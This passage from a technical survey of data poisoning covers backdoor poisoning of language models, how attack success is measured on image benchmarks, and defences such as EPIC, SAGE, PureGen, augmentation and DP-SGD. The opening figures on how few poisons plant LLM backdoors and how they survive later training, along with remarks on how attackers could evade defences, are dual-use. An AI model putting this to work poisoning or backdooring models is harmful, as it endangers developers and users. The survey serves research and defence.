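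- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed at least 23 poisons for a reliable attack on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but 15 or fewer on one with seven billion.

A pre-training attack also has to survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a four-billion-parameter model through three further stages of training, with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, far more than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The rate of at least one success in 32 attempts rose from 0.2% after pre-training to 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and was still 20.0% after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning. These results come from a single seed.

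Optimisation therefore seems to matter most when the attacker can add only a few poisons or has to hide the trigger. Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisons that had some effect, and the choice of examples should make the most difference when there are so few. An attacker who can add a few hundred plain examples may not need to search at all. A direct test would add random poisons until they worked as well as a set chosen by SAILS, then compare the cost of the extra poisons with that of the search, which Muhamed and colleagues put at $75–150 for one small-scale setting.

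## How transfer is measured, and how much the average hides

A published success rate is an average over targets, poison sets and victims. Two attacks with the same average can therefore give very different odds of success to an attacker who has one target and one chance. Papers also average over different things, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

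Researchers measure transfer by training many victims on one set of poisons. The clean data, the target, the attacker's label and the definition of success must also stay the same. If they make new poisons for each victim architecture, they instead measure how well the attack works when the attacker knows the architecture. This difference in method probably explains why Sleeper Agent has two very different success rates on VGG11.

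Researchers measure transfer by varying the victim's seed, training schedule, augmentation, optimiser, architecture and any pre-training. Changing these one at a time shows which changes break the attack, and changing several together is closer to attacking a real victim. Researchers also need victims trained on clean data, because some will give the target the attacker's label without any poison.

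Varying only the seed can miss what matters most. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of language models that had the same poisoned data but different learning rates. Sixteen of the models with the higher rate passed the paper's threshold for a successful attack, and none with the lower rate did. At the higher rate, eight of 18 models passed with each of the two seeds tested. (In half of the pairs, the two models may also have had different seeds.)

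### Why published rates disagree

Published success rates for gradient matching on ResNet-18, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, are 90% and 73% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 45% and 35% at 8/255. The differences within each budget probably come from the length of training and the choice of targets.

Older attacks varied even more. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoor attacks in settings close to the original papers, then changed one thing at a time. The clean-label backdoor perturbs images to raise a trained model's loss on them, then adds a patch faint enough to stay within the perturbation budget. The hidden-trigger backdoor makes poisons whose features match those of patched images. The table gives success rates over 100 trials for each attack.

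| Test | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| SGD, normalised and augmented data | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Perturbation budget of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture the attacker did not use | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

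The clean-label backdoor has the same rate in the first and last rows because its original test already used a different architecture for the victim. For convex polytope with SGD and augmentation, the paper's main text gives 19%, but its appendix gives 12%.

The ranking of attacks depends on the test settings. Feature collision ranks first in the original settings but last with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ranking also depends on the size of the dataset, even at a fixed poison rate of 1%. As the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

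The original experiments were also small. The feature collision and convex polytope papers used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, respectively, always with the same pre-trained models and mostly with one pair of classes. Success rates changed only modestly when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested random pairs, although they describe the change as dramatic. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random ones. For convex polytope the rates were 83% and 88%, a gap of about one standard error. Mirroring the target image had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate to 7% for feature collision and 40% for convex polytope. An attack designed around one photograph of a car may therefore fail on a slightly different photograph of the same car.

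### The benchmark of 2021

Schwarzschild and colleagues responded with a common test. It fixes 100 random choices of target, attacker's class and images to poison, so every attack faces the same cases. The perturbation budget is always 8/255. There are two kinds of victim on CIFAR-10:

- **Transfer learning:** the victim freezes a feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a linear classifier on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons.
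- **Training from scratch:** the victim trains a new network for 200 epochs on all 50,000 images, 500 of them poisons, with SGD and augmentation.

In both cases the attacker controls a tenth of one class, which is roughly what a single website could supply. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the largest source provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

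The attacker gets one trained ResNet-18. In transfer learning, the white-box test uses that network as the victim's feature extractor, and the black-box test uses a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2 that the attacker has not seen. A second version of the benchmark uses TinyImageNet and other architectures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | TinyImageNet, white-box | TinyImageNet, black-box |
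|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

Bullseye polytope succeeds far more often than the other attacks when the attacker knows the feature extractor. In the black-box setting, where the victim uses an extractor the attacker hasn't seen, it does about as well as the others on CIFAR-10. It still does better than them on TinyImageNet, but succeeds only 10.5% of the time. Some of the black-box successes may not be due to the poisons. In the CIFAR-10 test, victim models trained on clean data misclassify about 23% of images, so if their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.5% of targets would get the attacker's label by chance.

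Making the poisons with several architectures greatly improved black-box success, at least when many poisons were used. With 250 poisons, a whole class of the training set, feature collision's success rate rose from 17% to 69% in the black-box setting but fell from 93% to 79% in the white-box setting.

Reported results differ even on a shared benchmark. The benchmark paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 white-box rates for some attacks than its main table, such as 2% instead of 10% for the hidden-trigger backdoor. For gradient matching on MobileNetV2, Schwarzschild and colleagues report 25% and Geiping and colleagues report 36%, though a gap that size could be chance. The benchmark's official web page, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, lists feature collision at 32% in the TinyImageNet black-box test, while the paper lists 2%. The page also requires anyone submitting a new attack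 to publish the poisoned datasets, so that others can check the results without making new poisons.

Later studies still use the benchmark's cases or its versions of the attacks, although many attacks have appeared since. Experiments on availability attacks were also inconsistent, which led to a separate benchmark, *APBench*.

### Nine hundred attacks with one average

The benchmark trains one victim model per case, so an 80% success rate could mean that the attack succeeds 80% of the time on every target, or that it always succeeds on 80% of targets and never on the rest. Telling these apart requires training several victim models for each target.

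Xu and colleagues tested gradient matching on the first 100 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and ran eight trials with different seeds for each of the 900 cases. The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the cases succeeded every time, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time, or in at most three of the eight trials.

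The seed alone cannot produce this split, so most of the variation must come from differences between the cases. If every case had a 78.94% chance of success on each trial, about 15% of cases would succeed all eight times (0.7894⁸) and only about 1% would succeed three times or fewer.

Judging from the published split, success rates vary between cases with a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points. An average over ten cases therefore has a standard error of about 10 points, however many victims researchers train for each case. If they have the computing time to train 80 victims, training one for each of 80 cases instead of eight for each of ten would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. But they need several victims per case to find out which cases are reliable.

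Language model researchers often cannot afford to repeat each training run with different seeds. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an average success rate of 51% over 32 training runs with different subjects and models, with a variance of 0.08 (a standard deviation of 28 percentage points). Repeating every condition five times would have cost too much, so this spread combines the effects of seed, subject and model.

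### Predicting which targets will fall

Xu and colleagues tested whether clean models could predict the difficulty of a target. Their main measure is the share of correct predictions for an image x over many clean training runs:

EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_{m,n}(x) = y]

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy, f_{m,n} is the model from run m after epoch n, y is the true label, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 runs of 40 epochs each, so each image's score summarises 4,000 predictions. An image that models often get wrong during training is probably close to a decision boundary, where a few poisons can push it across.

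For aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest EPA and 47.28% on the 50 with the highest. Some low-EPA images need no poison, because a clean model already gives them the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 image–class pairs from a later comparison for this reason. Even if such pairs made up a quarter of the low-EPA cases, success on the rest would be about 92%.

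A model's confidence at the end of training did not work as a substitute for EPA. In one test, a group of images with lower EPA had a final confidence of 0.9999 in the true class, and the attack succeeded on them 90.5% of the time. The high-EPA group had a final confidence of 0.9985, and the attack succeeded 46.8% of the time.

Raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% increased attack success only from 64% to 73% on hard targets, the ten images with the highest EPA. On the ten with the lowest EPA, attacks succeeded 70% of the time at a poison rate of just 0.1%.

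EPA separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Over 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For bullseye polytope the correlation was −0.511. On TinyImageNet the prediction failed, and in one comparison the low-EPA images were harder to poison (25% success) than the high-EPA ones (66%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images per class, which makes the model's predictions erratic during training.

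EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues define a poisoning distance:

δ = the smallest η > 0 such that the model with parameters θ − ηa gives x the attacker's label

where θ is a clean model and a is the gradient of the attacker's loss. Despite the name, δ is a step size, and the parameters actually move by δ‖a‖. Take a linear classifier for two classes, with ‖x‖² = 25 and the usual classification loss. If the true class leads by 2, δ is about 0.09. If it leads by 4, δ is about 0.16.

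Computing δ requires only a trained model and takes about a second for all nine wrong classes. For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the attacker's classes that were easiest and hardest to achieve. The easiest had the shorter average distance for eight of the ten true classes. For ships, the easiest class had an average distance of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%, compared with 0.119 and 67% for the hardest. A companion measure, which applies the reachability bound from Gradient Cancelling to the shifted parameters, also ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten.

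### Three kinds of worst case

An attack can improve its average without doing any better on hard targets. If a new method made every case in the middle of Xu and colleagues' distribution succeed every time and changed nothing else, the average would rise by 4 to 10 points, depending on how the hard cases were distributed. When He and colleagues added SAPA to gradient matching at a budget of 16/255, they found a gain of 7 points, but the average doesn't show which targets produced it.

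Reporting the worst case as well would help, but the phrase has several meanings:

- **The worst target.** Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the images that are hardest to poison. This is the worst case for the attacker. A defender should worry most about the easiest images, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick those.
- **The worst training run.** SAPA aims at the retrained model on which the poisons work least well. In Xu and colleagues' test, 58.67% of cases survived the worst of eight runs, but a case with a 90% chance on each run would do so 43% of the time.
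- **The worst poison set.** In the SAILS experiments, success depended heavily on which examples the attacker chose. A defender faces the best set that the attacker can find, so tests with randomly chosen poisons can understate the risk.

An attack's poisons may work on every random seed for an easy target and fail on every seed for a hard one.

### Gradient alignment as a cause of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trace transfer to properties of the surrogate and the victim. In their availability attacks, the attacker wants to raise the model's loss on clean data. Let ĝ be the derivative of that loss with respect to a poison's pixels, taken through the surrogate's training, and let g be the same derivative for the victim. If the attacker can move the poison by a small distance ε, the best change on the surrogate is εĝ/‖ĝ‖. It raises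 the victim's loss by about

ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos(ĝ, g)

With ĝ = (1, 0), g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.3. Poisons made on the victim itself would raise it by 0.5, so the transferred attack keeps 60% of its strength, which equals the cosine of the angle between ĝ and g. The length of g measures how vulnerable the victim is, and the cosine measures how similarly the two models respond. Gradient matching also aligns gradients, but it compares two gradients with respect to the parameters of a single model. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the attacker's loss varies when the surrogate trains on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may choose poisons that work well on only one surrogate.

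The experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 500 training images and up to 20% poisons, and a small set of faces. The surrogates were SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a more and a less complex version obtained by varying regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. The victims also included random forests and neural networks.

More complex victims were easier to poison than simpler ones of the same type. Poisons usually transferred best when the surrogate's complexity matched the victim's, but on the faces, complex and simple surrogates did not differ significantly in how well their poisons transferred. Transfer also rose with the cosine, and the variability of the surrogate's loss mattered less.

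Later results support the idea that the surrogate should respond as the victim does. Gradient matching worked better when the surrogates included the victim's architecture, and when the attacker simulated the victim's augmentation. But matching the victim's complexity is not always best. In Lu and colleagues' availability attacks, poisons made on a convolutional network damaged logistic regression slightly more than poisons made on logistic regression itself.

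The variability of the loss also seems to matter more for deep networks. The surrogates that Demontis and colleagues used have convex training problems, so their losses are already fairly stable. In deep networks, MetaPoison needed many surrogates to avoid overfitting to a single one, and Engstrom and colleagues smoothed the network before taking metagradients through it.

Differences in transfer between the two directions are harder to explain. The cosine between two models is the same whichever one is the surrogate, so in the formula any difference must come from the victims' vulnerability. Souri and colleagues found better transfer from VGG11 to ResNet-18 than the reverse, which would make the residual network more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on ResNet20 worked well on VGG13 but not the other way round, which would make the residual network less vulnerable.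 The two studies used different networks and attacks, but Huang and colleagues also suggest that batch normalisation in the surrogate helps the attacker find better poisons, an effect that a formula for one small step does not include.

Complexity also cannot explain the split in Xu and colleagues' results, because every victim in that test had the same architecture and training recipe. The formula could still explain it if g were measured separately for each target and each attacker's class.

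## Finding and cleaning poisons before or during training

A victim who suspects poisoning can try to remove the poisons, or clean the perturbations out of the images, without knowing which target the attacker chose. The cleaning has to be thorough, because 50 poisons among 50,000 images gave the attack a 70% success rate on the targets that Xu and colleagues found easiest.

An optimised clean-label poison looks ordinary to a person but can leave three kinds of trace:

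- Its features may be unusual for its label. If the target is an aeroplane, a feature-collision poison labelled "frog" has the features of an aeroplane.
- Its training gradient may differ from those of other images in its class.
- Its pixels contain fine-grained noise that natural images lack.

Most of the image attacks described so far are not designed to hide these traces. A defence that catches these attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and designs poisons to evade it.

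### What people miss

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how well people find poisons by looking at images. They made 16 datasets from CIFAR-10, one for each attack, with 100 poisons among the 1,000 images in each. Forty-eight professional annotators from three data-labelling companies, three to a dataset, judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

In a study using CIFAR-10 images, human annotators caught about 90% of the poisons with wrong labels. In the five attacks that changed only the pixels, they missed over 86%. They also flagged about 9% of the clean images, so they did little better than chance on these attacks. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people may do better on larger photographs, which the study did not include.

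### Deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to find training images whose features do not fit their labels. For each training image, the defender takes the features from the layer before the classifier and finds the k training images with the closest features. If the most common label among those k images differs from the image's own label, the defender removes the image.

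Suppose an attacker surrounds a target frog with five poisons labelled "ship". With k = 11, at most four of a poison's 11 nearest neighbours are other poisons. If the other seven are labelled "frog", the defender removes the poison because its label differs from the majority. With k = 5, four of the five neighbours could be poisons, and the defender would then keep it. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images in a class. With a much larger k, the defender removes too many clean images.

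Against feature collision, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. Against convex polytope, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks succeeded afterwards. But the defender had a feature extractor trained on clean data, and both attacks work by moving the poisons' features towards the target's. Gradient matching isn't designed to do this, and in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that the filter lowered that attack's success rate only from 25% to 21%.

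Peri and colleagues did not test the filter against an adaptive attacker. They offer it as a simple baseline and say it may work less well when the poisons do not cluster near the target's class.

### EPIC: dropping isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest set that made the attack work without the others. When the victim trained from scratch, this set contained only 8% of the poisons, or about 40. They call these the effective poisons. They attribute the result to the small perturbation budget, which lets few images be altered enough for their gradients to come close to the target's.

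Effective poisons should stand out during training because their gradients move away from those of their own class and towards the target's. These gradients also differ from one another, because each poison started as a different image. Yang and colleagues found that the effective poisons' gradients grew apart after a few epochs, before the model had learned the attacker's label. The ineffective poisons' gradients formed larger clusters. Dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons.

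Their defence, Effective Poison Identification (EPIC), works during training:

1. Train on all the data for 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, a cheap substitute for the full gradient.
3. Within each class, choose a set of medoids, which are images whose gradients best represent the rest. The medoids make up 10–30% of the data.
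4. Assign every image to the medoid with the closest gradient, and drop any medoid that has no other image assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

On the 100 benchmark cases with a budget of 8/255, EPIC with 10% medoids cut gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 2.3%. Accuracy fell from 94.95% to 92.5%, and training took 110 minutes instead of 78. With 30% medoids, the success rate fell to 0.7%, but accuracy fell to 87%. Against Sleeper Agent, EPIC lowered the success rate from 79% to 12%.

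Gradient matching need not produce isolated poisons, because it aligns only their average gradient with the attacker's. If the attacker's gradient is (1, 0), two poisons with gradients (1, 5) and (1, −5) average to exactly that. Each poison's gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the attacker's, and both could be close to the gradients of clean images. The small number of effective poisons is also hard to reconcile with Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet test, in which all five attacks still worked after a random half of the training set was removed. But halving the clean data may have reduced the number of poisons needed.

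Poisons that resemble each other are also a difficulty. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor attack that adds one optimised pattern to many images of a class, which probably makes their gradients similar. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that EPIC lowered Narcissus's average success rate only from 44% to 27%, and that the rate for the most vulnerable class was still 85%.

Yang and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but do not test one. An attacker would have to make the effective poisons cluster, either by steering their gradients along similar paths or by choosing suitable starting images. Yang and colleagues expect the first approach to be too demanding. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* already synthesises starting images with an image generator to make more potent poisons.

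### Meta-Sift: finding a few clean images

Many defences need a reference set of images known to be clean, and a small mistake in this set can make them fail. One detector that Zeng and colleagues tested caught 99.95% of poisons when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

Their method, Meta-Sift, tries to find a clean reference set inside the poisoned data. It assumes that a model trained on clean images will do badly on poisons, and looks for a subset B that solves

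max over B of the loss of θ*(B) on the images outside B

where θ*(B) is the model trained on B, and B must contain at least half of the data. This is a bilevel problem like the attacker's, and Meta-Sift makes it manageable in a similar way. It gives every image a weight between 0 and 1, takes one simulated training step on the weighted data, and differentiates through that step to improve the weights. It averages the weights over several runs, with randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and keeps the images with the highest weights.

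On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in all 12 attack settings tested, though these did not include gradient matching. It can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a reference set but too little to train a good model.

Zeng and colleagues tested adaptive attackers who knew the method and had the whole training set. In one test, the attacker perturbed the poisons until Meta-Sift's trained models gave them high weights. The defender then trained new models on the altered data, and the 1,000 highest-weighted images were still all clean. Retraining uncertainty helped the defender here, because the attacker had fitted the poisons to models that the defender did not reuse. A stronger attacker would account for that retraining while making the poisons, and Zeng and colleagues leave this attack as an open question.

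### SAGE: learning from two known poisons

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has already verified a few training images, some as clean and some as poisoned. Its default CIFAR-10 setting uses 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A classifier trained on 22 images would overfit, so SAGE trains nothing on them. It compares each remaining image with the 22, using a feature extractor trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100.

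The extractor learns to place images of the same class close together. Each training batch contains reference images and query images. The method predicts each query image's label from its similarity to the labelled references, then uses the prediction errors to adjust the extractor.

To find poisons, SAGE uses the same rule with the verified images as references. Let s_j be the cosine similarity between a candidate's features and those of verified image j, and let g_j be 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The candidate's score is

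score = Σ exp(τ s_j) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_j)

where both sums run over the verified images. The number τ, which SAGE learns along with the extractor, sets how strongly the closest images dominate, and is about 13 in one of the paper's tests. SAGE removes the candidate if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose the poisons are labelled "ship", and a candidate ship has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two verified clean ships and 0 to everything else. Its score is 0.93, so SAGE removes it. A second candidate, with a similarity of 0.6 to the poisons and 0.8 to the clean ships, scores 0.07. Without the two clean ships in the verified set, the second candidate would score above 0.99, because the poisons would be the only ships to compare it with. This fits the finding that SAGE removed about 1,500–2,200 clean images when the verified clean images were chosen at random, compared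 with about 180–220 when every class had the same number of them.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poisons and three perturbation budgets. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisons on average, and the attack succeeded in at most 5% of trials, or one in 20. The next table gives their results for gradient matching at 16/255.

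| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift, used as a filter | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE removed fewer than 900 images at each of the three budgets for gradient matching, while EPIC removed more than 19,000. EPIC dropped 41% of the clean images but only 12% of the poisons. This is consistent with the claim that most poisons are ineffective and lie in clusters, but finding the effective ones this way discards many clean images. Meta-Sift did poorly because Han and colleagues used it for a task it was not designed for, removing the images it ranked lowest instead of keeping those it ranked highest.

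The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-nearest neighbours removed less than 0.5% of the images, yet accuracy fell by nearly five points. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy that much, so the defended and undefended victims probably differed in some other part of their training, which may also have weakened the attack. The number of poisons found is better evidence for SAGE because it doesn't depend on the victim's training.

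SAGE did less well in other tests. On TinyImageNet it found 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and lowered the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It lowered Narcissus's success rate from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoor attacks still succeeded on 27–46% of triggered images.

The two known poisons may be hard to find. At a poison rate of 1%, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to inspect an average of 200 randomly chosen images to find two, or 4,000 at the 0.05% rate used in the ImageNet attacks. The annotators in the Meta-Sift study could not do this by eye, because at their error rates they would flag about 14 of the 100 poisons in a set of 10,000 images, along with about 900 clean ones. Assuming two known poisons is more realistic after an incident, when investigators may have traced some. Even then, a poison wrongly verified as clean could mislead SAGE, and Han and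 colleagues did not test such mistakes. None of the other defences in the table were given known poisons.

Han and colleagues discuss adaptive attackers but don't test any. They argue that an attacker who lacks the extractor's parameters cannot calculate the scores, and that even one who has them cannot know which images the expert will verify. But CIFAR-100 is public, so an attacker could train a surrogate extractor. The attacker could also make the poisons less alike, so that knowing two of them would help little in finding the rest. Han and colleagues consider varied poisons the more fundamental threat, although the variation might weaken the attack.

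### Purifying every image

A victim can also keep the poisoned images and try to remove the noise from their pixels. PureGen, by Bhat and colleagues, does this to every training image with a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like.

One version uses an energy-based model, which assigns a low number, the energy E(x), to natural-looking images and a higher one to others. It repeatedly updates each image x by

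x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · random noise

where η is the step size. The noise disrupts the poison's perturbation, and the gradient pulls the image back towards a natural appearance. After about 150 steps, a poisoned image was closer to its clean original than to its poisoned version. Many more steps would start to change what the picture shows. The other version uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image over 75 steps and then removes it.

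Bhat and colleagues compared both versions with EPIC and with ordinary JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail. These are their CIFAR-10 results for victims trained from scratch, with 1% poisons:

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus, average | Narcissus, worst class | Accuracy under gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 44% | 94% | 94.8% |
| EPIC | 10% | 27% | 85% | 85.1% |
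| JPEG | 0% | 1.8% | 4.1% | 90.0% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 93.0% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 90.9% |

JPEG compression did nearly as well as PureGen and needed almost no computation. The difference was larger on CINIC-10, a bigger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. There, the Narcissus attack succeeded 19% of the time on average after JPEG compression, and 92% of the time for the worst class. After PureGen, it succeeded 5–8% of the time on average and 8–29% for the worst class.

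PureGen doesn't need a clean copy of the victim's data. Its generative models learned from other datasets, and most still worked when their own training images contained Narcissus poisons. Purifying CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 with the diffusion model, compared with about an hour to train the classifier. A stronger Narcissus attack, which poisoned 10% of the data with a budget of 16/255, still succeeded 69–78% of the time against either model alone and 54% of the time against the best combination of them.

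*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), a successor from largely the same group, is much faster. It compresses each image into an 8 × 8 grid of codes, each chosen from a list of 512, and rebuilds the image from the codes in a single pass. The codes are meant to have enough capacity for the picture but not for the poison's noise. With this defence, gradient matching succeeded 0% of the time and Narcissus 1.6%, with accuracies of 92.8% and 94.6% respectively. The paper describes the rebuilt images as nearly lossless, which is puzzling because the 64 nine-bit codes take up only 72 bytes, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072.

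Bhat and colleagues and Branch and colleagues report only attacks that were not designed to survive purification. This can matter a great deal. Random cropping and mirroring stopped most gradient-matching attacks only until the attacker included them while making the poisons. An attacker could include a purifier in the same way, although it removes more detail than cropping does and perhaps no small perturbation would survive it. *ECLIPSE* (2024) purifies data against availability attacks, using a diffusion model trained on very few clean images. It did test an adaptive attack and reports that the defence withstood it.

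## Changing the training: augmentation, noise, adversarial training and voting

Poisoning attacks rely on predicting how the victim will train, so a victim can try to defeat them by training differently. But the attacker may be able to simulate the change, as with random cropping and mirroring. A change in training is therefore a lasting defence only if the attacker can't simulate it, or if the poisons stay weak even when the attacker does. Most such changes also make the victim's model somewhat less accurate. Voting schemes, by contrast, offer a guarantee that holds even against an attacker who can predict every training step.

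### Mixing images

Several augmentations alter images much more than cropping does. Mix-Up blends whole images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Cutout blanks out a patch, and MaxUp makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the adaptive attack, the attacker trained the surrogate with the victim's augmentation.

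| Victim's augmentation | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and mirroring only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mix-Up, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mix-Up, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The paper's title overstates how well the defences work against gradient matching. The methods that lowered accuracy by less than one point still let the adaptive attack succeed at least 60% of the time, and the only one that held it to 20% lowered accuracy by six points. CutMix appears to do better against the adaptive attack than against the basic one, but with 20 runs per figure the difference could be due to chance.

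Mix-Up probably works partly by shrinking the perturbation. Blending two images halves a perturbation of 16/255 on average, and blending four cuts it to a quarter. Borgnia and colleagues argue that an attacker can prepare for Mix-Up because the whole perturbation is still in the blended image, but can't prepare for CutMix because the location of the cut isn't known in advance. But attackers don't know where a random crop will fall either, and they overcame that by averaging over many crops. The adaptive attack here changed only the surrogate's training and did not mix the poisons while making them, so a stronger attack may be possible.

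CutMix was more useful against a simple backdoor that puts a small patch on the training images of one class. When every image in the class carried the patch, the backdoor worked 100% of the time with ordinary training or Mix-Up, but 36% with CutMix. Clean accuracy rose from 85% to 94%, because the model could no longer rely on the patch to recognise that class. When 10% of the class carried the patch, CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 57% to 23%.

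### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A victim can also limit how much any one example changes the model. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that poisons tend to have longer gradients than clean examples, pointing in different directions. They call a defence that reduces these differences gradient shaping, and used DP-SGD to do it. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, DP-SGD replaces the average gradient with

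(1/B) [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Clipping shortens every gradient longer than C to length C. The noise is Gaussian, and its size is a chosen multiple of C.

Suppose a batch of 100 contains one poison with a gradient of length 10. It shifts the average gradient by 0.1 without clipping, and by 0.01 with clipping to length C = 1. But ten such poisons pushing the same way shift the average by 0.1 even with clipping.

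Hong and colleagues used feature collision to attack models that a victim retrained with poisoned data. For a linear classifier of shopping records, clipping reduced the success rate of a single poison from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could add several poisons, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping level, and the strictest level only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise lowered the success rate to 7%, but the classifier lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

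Noise must be large to hide the poisons because their gradients consistently push the model in the same direction. Over T steps, these aligned gradients add up in proportion to T, while independent noise grows only with √T. Noise this large also hides much of what the model would learn from the clean data, especially late in training, when clean gradients are small. Hong and colleagues suggest scaling the noise to the gradients' average length, but leave this to future work.

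Gradient matching uses hundreds of poisons, so clipping alone should do little against it. In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, the basic attack still succeeded 77% of the time under light noise. Heavier noise cut that to 1% but lowered clean accuracy to 81.6%, and an attacker who simulated the clipping and noise still succeeded 40% of the time. In Geiping and colleagues' original gradient-matching experiments, getting the success rate below 15% required giving up more than 20 points of accuracy.

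DP-SGD also failed against one availability attack, which added 4,320 poisons, nearly all copies of a single image, to 10,800 clean images. The linear classifier lost 18% of its accuracy with ordinary training and 22% with the strictest clipping tested on this attack.

### Training on freshly made poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, have the victim attack its own model during training. They adapted adversarial training to use poisons instead of images altered to raise the model's loss. Each training step works as follows:

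1. Split the batch at random into images to poison (75% in the main tests) and stand-in targets.
2. Give the targets a wrong label, the most common label among the images to poison.
3. Run five iterations of gradient matching on the current model, to make poisons that push the targets towards that label.
4. Train on the poisons and the targets together, all with their correct labels.

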